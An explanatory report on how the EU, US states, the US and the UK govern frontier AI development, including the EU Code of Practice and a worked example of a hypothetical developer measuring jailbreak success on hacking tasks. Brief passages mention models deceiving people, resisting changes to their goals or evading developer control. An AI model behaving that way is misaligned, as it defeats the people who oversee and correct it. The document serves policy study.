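# Government guidance on AI development and how technical research reaches it

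## Who sets rules and guidance for AI development

Public authorities use laws, codes, agreements, standards and research programmes to tell the makers of advanced AI models what to document, test and report. Most of this guidance dates from after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The European Union has the broadest statute, the AI Act. The United States has no federal counterpart and relies on executive orders, voluntary agreements and state laws, while the United Kingdom has put most of its effort into a government body that tests models. All three rely on technical knowledge held largely by companies and universities, so how research reaches officials matters nearly as much as how the rules are worded.

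### How developers make a model, and where governments step in

A language model begins as a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict the next fragment of text (a "token") across trillions of tokens, and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. This takes enormous computing power, and European law uses the amount as a rough measure of ability. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to be a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models, and its developer must notify the European Commission. The number of operations is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens is almost exactly at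 the threshold.

Developers train the text predictor further to make it useful. They show it examples of good answers, then reward outputs that human or automatic graders rate highly, until it follows instructions, refuses some requests and can work through long tasks. Few government rules single out this stage, and Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute, thinks this is becoming a problem. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. It proposes working with companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but says it does not want to impose requirements.

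Governments are more active at the testing stage. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with protocols "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. In the United States, similar testing happens by agreement with developers. The government's testing centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can also see capabilities the safeguards would normally block.

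The developer then releases the model, either through a product or by publishing the parameters for anyone to download. A June 2026 US order invites developers to give the government access before release, and in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). After release, the developer monitors the model for misuse and failure. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

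### Evaluations, interpretability and chain of thought

Regulators can learn about a model from its behaviour, its internal workings or its written reasoning, and each is described in different terms.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or does under safeguards. For example, a tester might hide a short password in a protected file on a practice computer network and ask the model to retrieve it. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts scores 30%. If testers give the same model better software tools and more time, it may succeed in seven. They call this extra effort elicitation, and because it can raise scores, a low score is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

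Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A model converts text into long lists of numbers at each of its layers. A researcher can give it several hundred true statements and several hundred false ones, record the numbers at one layer, and fit a probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers that comes out high for the true statements and low for the false ones. If the probe also separates true from false statements that were not used to fit it, the model's internal activity carries information about truth. This does not show that the model uses the information when it answers, which is harder to establish.

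Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. For example, a model asked when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes may write that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, that an hour after 14:50 is 15:50, and that another 35 minutes makes it 16:25, before answering "16:25". Much of the appeal of this text is that an official with no training in machine learning can follow it. But the model generates the text as part of its output, and it may not be a complete or accurate record of the computation that produced the answer.

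### Five kinds of instrument

Governments use five kinds of instrument, and they differ greatly in legal force.

A statute binds everyone within its scope and carries penalties. The main current example is the AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models. The Act takes effect in stages. The first bans applied from 2 February 2025, and governance provisions bearing on general-purpose AI followed on 2 August 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest Wave of Obligations Under the EU AI Act Take Effect* (2025).

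A code of practice is voluntary, but it explains how to comply with a binding law. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, usually called "the Code", gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

A voluntary agreement may have no law behind it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia were at the White House meeting, and that the administration was weighing whether to turn the commitments into binding regulation. For now, the commitments create no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead,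 project optimism and police yourselves." Six weeks later, the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were keeping their commitments, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

A technical standard describes how to do something, such as secure a data centre or run a test. It isn't binding until a law or contract refers to it. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) describes draft SP 800-239, from the US measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as an analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centres, with basic recommendations. Unfinished standards can also delay when a law's duties take effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and Lawfare's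 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay depended on whether the supporting standards were ready.

Research funding affects what people will know about AI in five years, though it doesn't require anything of developers. The US National Science Foundation is a major federal funder of AI research. It reports that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power, has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students.

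This ranking describes the instruments as written. A government can also restrict a developer through a law that isn't specifically about AI safety. According to the Wilson Center, the US administration used a temporary export control in June 2026 to limit foreign access to an Anthropic model after the company's partners had flagged ways around its safeguards.

### The main bodies

The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. The Commission created the office by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the AI Act was final. By 2026 it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

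The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. It is the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing commercial models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded in November 2023. It tests models, does its own safety research and advises ministers. It has more than 100 technical staff and, by its own figures, a budget of £66 million a year.

US states write and enforce their own AI laws. In California, for example, the attorney general enforces a 2025 law on the most advanced models, and the state's emergency services office collects the incident reports required under it. But a December 2025 federal executive order set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge, and the next month the Department of Justice formed a task force to challenge such laws in court.

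The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that, on the same day as the accord, Trump ordered that "super intelligence" replace the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but everything it issued before the autumn of 2026 carries the older name. In December, NIST (2026) released the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework.

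### Why governments need outside knowledge

Legislators can require a "state of the art" evaluation without knowing what one involves. Someone then has to decide what the phrase means and whether a developer's evaluation satisfies it. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, asked how well equipped governments were to do this. They read the AI Act, two US documents (President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the earlier "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights") and two Chinese regulations. They listed the technical abilities each text assumed and compared them with what researchers could actually do.

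They found gaps in all four areas they looked at, so a developer who wanted to comply could lack a reliable way to do so. On data, texts in all three jurisdictions called for privacy or data protection, but no robust method existed to stop a language model from leaking personal information under attack. On computing power, the EU and the US wanted to know about large training runs, but nobody had a way to verify that one was taking place. On models, evaluations did not exist for a wide range of risks, and it was unclear how far to trust those that did exist. On outputs, detecting AI-generated material without a watermark remained difficult.

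The second gap was in technical staff. Fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates in the United States went into government, while more than 65% went into the private sector. These figures are limited evidence because they come from a 2017 survey of one country, and Reuel and colleagues concede that there was little empirical evidence about how prepared governments were. They rely more on an analogy to argue that expertise matters. Before the Boeing 737 groundings, engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully grasp the risks of the flight-control software involved in the crashes, and the software was classified as low-risk and so received less scrutiny.

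Hiring contractors or deferring to standards bodies does not solve the problem. Few independent organisations could test advanced models in 2024, and standards bodies draw most of their experts from the industry that must follow their standards. Reuel and colleagues therefore urged researchers to get involved, either part-time through advisory panels, standards committees and responses to calls for comments, or full-time in government, think tanks or auditing firms.

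Much of what they wanted now exists. The AI Office has a technical staff and, since June 2026, a Scientific Panel of independent experts to advise it. CAISI and AISI have published a joint preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In July 2026 NIST unveiled a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

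The strength of these institutions seems much less certain, especially in Washington. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, AISI. It lost two directors in 2026, one within days of being hired, and by November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The administration also plans to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. AISI has more money but no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its access depends on companies' goodwill and has been under threat. The AI Office has the legal power, but the research group Pour Demain judged its projected staff and budget inadequate for the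 enforcement work ahead.

The gap in tools is harder to measure than the gap in staff. In October 2026, AISI believed that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, so the gap in tools, at least, does not seem to have closed.

### Timeline

- **May 2024:** The Council of the EU gives the AI Act its final approval.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
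- **2 February 2025:** The first eight bans apply.
- **July 2025:** The EU publishes the Code; the White House launches America's AI Action Plan.
- **2 August 2025:** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **November 2025:** The Commission proposes amendments to the AI Act, the "AI omnibus".
- **5 May 2026:** CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
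- **7 May 2026:** EU negotiators reach political agreement on the omnibus.
- **June 2026:** The US issues its order on early access to models; the EU appoints the Scientific Panel.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin.
- **August 2026:** The White House finalises its voluntary testing framework.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House accord.
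- **December 2026:** The AI Act's ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual material, takes effect.
- **9 December 2026:** NIST releases its draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for comment.

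## What the EU Code asks developers to document and decide

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the makers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Code is meant to show how to meet these requirements. It has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. That chapter is 40 pages long and contains ten commitments, most of them divided into numbered "measures".

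Prović, who works at the AI Office, reported in *From Code to Compliance* (2025) that the independent experts who drafted the chapter expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies at any one time. Prović put the number of models above the 10^25 threshold at about 33 in July 2025. One company can have several models, so the two figures are closer than they look. Still, Prović considers the threshold a crude measure that could cover more companies than the drafters wanted.

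The Code asks a company to write down in advance how it will judge risk. The company then looks for the risks of a particular model, measures them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Once the risks are acceptable, it may release the model, and it sends the AI Office a report explaining why.

### The safety framework

The written policy comes first. OpenAI and Anthropic already had documents of this kind before the Code existed, but a signatory now has to commit itself on points that a voluntary policy could leave open. Its safety framework must contain:

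- the "trigger points" during a model's life at which the company will run quick tests, and why it chose them;
- the levels of risk, or "tiers", that it will use to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the safeguards each tier demands;
- an estimate of when it expects to have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far, with the assumptions behind the estimate;
- whether governments or other outsiders have any say in the decision to proceed;
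- who inside the company is responsible for what, and how the company will update the document.

The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there are signs of trouble, the company must check whether the framework still suits its models and whether its staff have followed it, and record any breaches and the reasons for them.

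Trigger points are needed because a full risk assessment is too slow to repeat every week. Between full assessments, a signatory runs lighter, often automated tests and starts a deeper assessment if the results warrant one. It must complete the full assessment before release and repeat it whenever it has reason to think its earlier conclusion no longer holds.

### Finding and measuring the risks

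Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever the model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents of these kinds much easier to cause, or much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
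- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The company must then look for other systemic risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, concentration of power and animal welfare. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

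Besides what the model can do, the company must consider what the model tends to do, such as deceiving people or resisting changes to its goals, and the conditions it will operate in, such as its access to tools or a lack of human supervision. For each risk, the company writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen.

For the analysis, staff gather information that doesn't depend on the model, from research papers, incident databases or expert interviews. They also test the model, including with open-ended tests meant to find unexpected behaviour. Outside evaluators normally have to test it too. Staff then work out the steps by which an ability could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a matrix of likelihood against impact, or a probability distribution.

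### Deciding whether to proceed

For the four compulsory risks, the company must define measurable tiers in terms of the model's capabilities. "The model solves half of these hacking tasks" would qualify, but "the model could help hackers" is too vague to measure. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached, so the company has to add a tier if its model reaches the highest one. For other risks, the company may use different criteria where tiers don't fit.

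The tier a model reaches determines which safeguards the company's framework requires. The company then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so reaching a tier does not in itself rule out release. The Code leaves each signatory to choose its own level of acceptable risk and requires it to justify the choice.

Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin, in case the judgement is wrong in one of three ways. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may have missed something, for instance because the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. The safeguards may fail once people try to get around them. The Code gives no figure for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate" to the risk.

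Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must address them before proceeding. It may have to withhold the model, restrict access or recall a model already on sale, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Because the rule covers development and use, a company can't avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) similarly argues that the AI Act itself may still apply to a model that is never released to the public.

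Commitment 5 lists possible safeguards. A company can filter dangerous material out of the training data, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, train it to refuse certain requests, or release it to vetted users first. The safeguards the company chooses have to withstand deliberate attack, including "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) and further training meant to remove the refusals.

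Commitment 6 covers theft of the model. The company's defences must account for insiders and for outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### The Model Report

The Model Report is the company's case for release. It centres on a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Those conditions are probably the more useful part for a regulator, because the AI Office can check months later whether any of them have arisen. The company must also explain how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

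The rest of the report gives the supporting evidence. It describes the model, its training, its expected uses and how the company intends it to behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything). It includes all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks, and explains how the testers ran and scored each evaluation and how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full capability. The company attaches any reports by outside evaluators, or explains why it has none, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must also mention any development that affects risk more broadly, such as a much more efficient design or a chain of thought that people find harder to read.

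For each relevant evaluation, the AI Office gets at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection stops a company from sending only flattering examples, but if a model misbehaves in 10% of its test runs, five random samples will include no misbehavior 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). With 50 samples, that falls to about 0.5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company must always include particular runs that materially affected its understanding of a risk.

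The report is due by the day the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, it can allow up to 15 extra business days, provided the company immediately sends an interim version with the justification. The AI Office may therefore receive the full report after the public has started using the model. The Code does not require the Office's approval before release, so it does not create a licensing system.

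A company must update the report when it has reason to think the justification no longer holds. New tools, a serious incident or a better testing method could each be enough. If the update is needed because of a change the company wants to make, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send a new version of the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

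The Code also exempts a "similarly safe or safer" model from six-monthly updates and from outside evaluation before release. To qualify, the model must score no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must see no materially different way for it to cause harm. The rule for choosing the reference seems generous, since it can be a model that was on sale before July 2025 and never went through the Code's process, as long as the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

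The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, otherwise thinks well of the chapter but objects that this significantly limits outside scrutiny (CSET, 2025).

### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 is about people. It divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities, and a company that allocates them as follows is presumed to comply with Measure 8.1:

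| Responsibility | Who holds it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or independent body | Watches over the whole process |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Manage the risks that their own work creates |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products | Assesses risks and monitors how the owners handle them |
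| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Tells the board whether the process is adequate |

Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as one board member in place of a committee. Under Measure 8.2, the board must also make sure the people with these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture" and lists seven signs of one. In such a company, leaders explain the framework to staff, and people can challenge decisions about risk. Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the staff who assess risk are independent enough to do it honestly. Anonymous surveys find that employees feel able to raise concerns and know where to take them. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy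 every year and doesn't retaliate against anyone who takes well-founded information about systemic risks to the authorities. Some of these signs, such as the surveys and yearly reminders, leave written records, but it's hard to see how the AI Office would check the tone set by a chief executive.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) is a legal analysis of how to interpret these requirements. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries to produce priorities for companies and a detailed checklist. It follows the usual methods of European legal interpretation, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality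 and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect.

The choice of interpretive method can decide a case. For example, a chief risk officer might run no product team but have a bonus that depends on launching products on time. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the company has kept the two jobs apart. But the surrounding text includes Measure 8.3, which refers to incentives and independence, and the jobs are probably separated so that a senior person can object to a launch. Both points count against the company.

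### An example: a model reaches a cyber tier

The Code prescribes no particular tiers, but METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides examples. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer and warns that the safeguards it lists may not be sufficient. A model reaches its cyber tier when, with good elicitation, it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must be able to protect its parameters from most attackers. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities.

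Suppose an imaginary developer, Heron, adopts this tier. It assembles 40 eight-hour challenges and decides to treat the tier as reached at 35% instead of 50%, to leave a safety margin. Following METR's example, it runs a quick test each time "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) doubles.

The model solves 11 of the 40 challenges (28%) at one doubling and 17 (43%) at the next. The second score is still below 50%, but with so few challenges, chance alone could shift it by about 15 percentage points in either direction. It is also above Heron's 35% line, so Heron pauses training until its security team has finished protecting the parameters. If the forecast in its framework had been more accurate, the protection would have been ready.

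Heron runs the full assessment before release. With better software tools and more time, the model solves 26 of the 40 challenges (65%), which removes any doubt about its tier. Heron limits advanced hacking help to verified users and trains the model to refuse it to everyone else. When Heron's testers then pose as unverified users, the model solves 2 challenges without a jailbreak and 12 (30%) with one. Heron's framework allows no more than 10% under attack, so the risk is not acceptable and Heron cannot release the model under Measure 4.2.

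Heron adds a filter and tests again, and the jailbreak works on 3 of the 40 challenges, or 7.5%. Although that looks good enough, the true rate could still be nearly 20% because the sample is small, so Heron builds a set of 400 challenges. The attack succeeds on 24 of them, or 6%, and the true rate is probably below 9%. Heron has also assessed the other three compulsory risks and found them acceptable. Its model has reached the only cyber tier in its framework, so Heron must add a higher one, perhaps for challenges that take an expert 40 hours.

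On release day, Heron sends the AI Office its Model Report. The report includes the 65% and 6% figures side by side, with at least five random samples from each evaluation. Heron states that its justification would fail if a new jailbreak succeeds more than 10% of the time, or if any new tool makes the model better at hacking. Four months later, its product team wants to connect the model to an automatic scanner for software flaws. That meets the second condition, so Heron must reassess the risk and update the report before launching the feature.

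Four numbers decided the outcome (eight hours, 50%, 35% and 10%), and none of them came from the Code.

### Who has signed, and what signing does

By August 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The European Commission lists xAI separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI must therefore show by other means that it complies on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

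The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. According to CSET, following the Code also creates a "presumption of conformity" with the Act. If so, the AI Office can overturn that presumption, because the Code's opening page states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act, and the Commission expects it to explain how, for instance with a "gap analysis" comparing its own measures with those in the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta, which refused to sign, may therefore still have its measures compared with the Code's. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and each signatory can then decide whether to sign the new text.

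For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. Just before the change, OpenAI described how its safety work matched the Code, as Daws reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026). By late November the Commission was questioning two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

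### Burden, vagueness and self-set tiers

When the Code came out, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that companies have long attacked the EU's digital rules as too burdensome. Meta's Joel Kaplan complained that the Code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the AI Act. The European Commission replies that the Code is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the Act.

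That may settle the legal point, but it doesn't show that the work is light. CSET praises the chapter because it goes far beyond what the industry was doing, and reports that almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept. A better argument is that the Code itself limits the work. Small companies can write shorter reports, nobody has to repeat an assessment that is still valid, and the most demanding steps don't apply to models that are no more dangerous than existing ones.

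The law firm Paul Weiss had a different criticism, that the final version replaced much of the earlier detail on what a framework should contain with general principles. The chapter relies heavily on the word "appropriate", and the glossary's definition, "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, doesn't clarify much. Prović gives a case for leaving some flexibility, since very specific rules on a fast-moving technology can be obsolete before they take effect, and formal technical standards take years to write. The AI Office can also fill gaps as they appear, through guidance and a taskforce of signatories that it chairs.

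This is reasonable guidance for a company, but it is less useful to an official comparing two companies. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk, which makes their results hard to compare. Developers also pay less consistent attention to special arrangements such as "trusted access" programmes, which can change a model's biological risks. The AI Office has little visibility into how companies handle worrying results internally. GovAI makes nine recommendations for addressing these problems.

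The most serious objection is that companies set their own tiers. CSET accepts this but replies that companies must set them in advance, so they can't relax their standards when a launch is near. The Code protects against this less than CSET suggests, because a company can approve its first framework as little as two weeks before release and can revise its tiers later if it records what it changed and why. The AI Office would see the change, but the Code gives it no veto. It would have to rely on its powers under the Act, such as requesting corrective measures.

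Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, takes the objection further. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and she argues that no rule compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Measure 10.1 of the Code already requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and to be able to justify their choice of methods, but they have to produce this material only when the AI Office asks for it, and the public has no right to see it.

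## How duties on developers differ in the United States and Asia

California requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks on their websites, whereas the EU Code asks them to publish only a summary. New York has copied most of California's law, and the White House has spent a year trying to override state AI laws in general. China and South Korea focus more on services that reach the public and on telling people when they are dealing with AI.

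### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It is milder than SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The law covers "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold comes from President Biden's rescinded order (DLA Piper, 2025) and is ten times the EU's. By the usual estimate, a model with 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion training tokens would just exceed it. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer", but the heavier duties apply only to "large" ones. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a developer is large if it and its affiliates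 had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing is therefore not a large frontier developer, however powerful its model is.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". Roughly, this is the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The list is close to the EU's four compulsory risks but omits large-scale manipulation.

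Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to explain how the company uses recognised standards, sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and applies safeguards. The framework must also cover outside assessment, the security of model parameters, internal governance and the risks of using a model inside the company. The company chooses the thresholds itself, as under the Code. Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California Sets Standards for AI Transparency* (2025) explains that the company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

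Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The basic report is short and covers such things as the model's intended uses, languages and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Companies can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

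The state receives relatively little information that isn't public. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state's emergency services office, and developers report critical safety incidents to the same office. The state requires no equivalent of the EU's Model Report.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists the violations: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework, failing to report an incident, and breaking one's own framework. Releasing a dangerous model is not on the list. The attorney general can enforce a company's commitment not to release a model above a certain threshold, but has much less to enforce if the framework says only that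 the company will "consider" the results. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A firm with $50 billion in revenue could lose $1 million, or 0.002% of its revenue, for one violation in California. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would cost the same firm $1.5 billion.

California may soon change who is covered. Its *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend any changes.

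### New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois

New York has passed two versions of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, available on the New York State Senate website, repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a new one.

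New York's original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The new version drops the cost test and adopts California's definition of a frontier model. It also adopts California's $500 million revenue threshold and lowers the penalties, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the new version closely follows California's SB 53 in many respects, so a company that already publishes a framework under the California law has done most of the work needed to comply in New York.

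New York differs mainly in creating a dedicated office, within its Department of Financial Services, to administer the law. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and share its running costs. A company that operates a large frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement can be fined $1,000 a day, according to the bill published by the New York State Senate. Large developers also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*).

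The act's rulemaking power could matter more than any of this, because a permanent office with its own funding can learn from the filings and ask for better ones.

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Its list of violations is essentially the same as the one in California's law, and neither list includes releasing a dangerous model.

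Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law on 7 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law closely follows the other two and has the same maximum fines as New York's, but it also requires large developers to have third-party audits from 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere.

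### The federal effort to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a conflicting state law. A president can't override state law by order alone. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump therefore directed federal agencies to pressure the states by other means while the administration asks Congress for a statute. The full text is in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

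The first means is litigation. The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and a memo of 9 January 2026 established it. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The commerce argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers in other states keep pigs (*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*).

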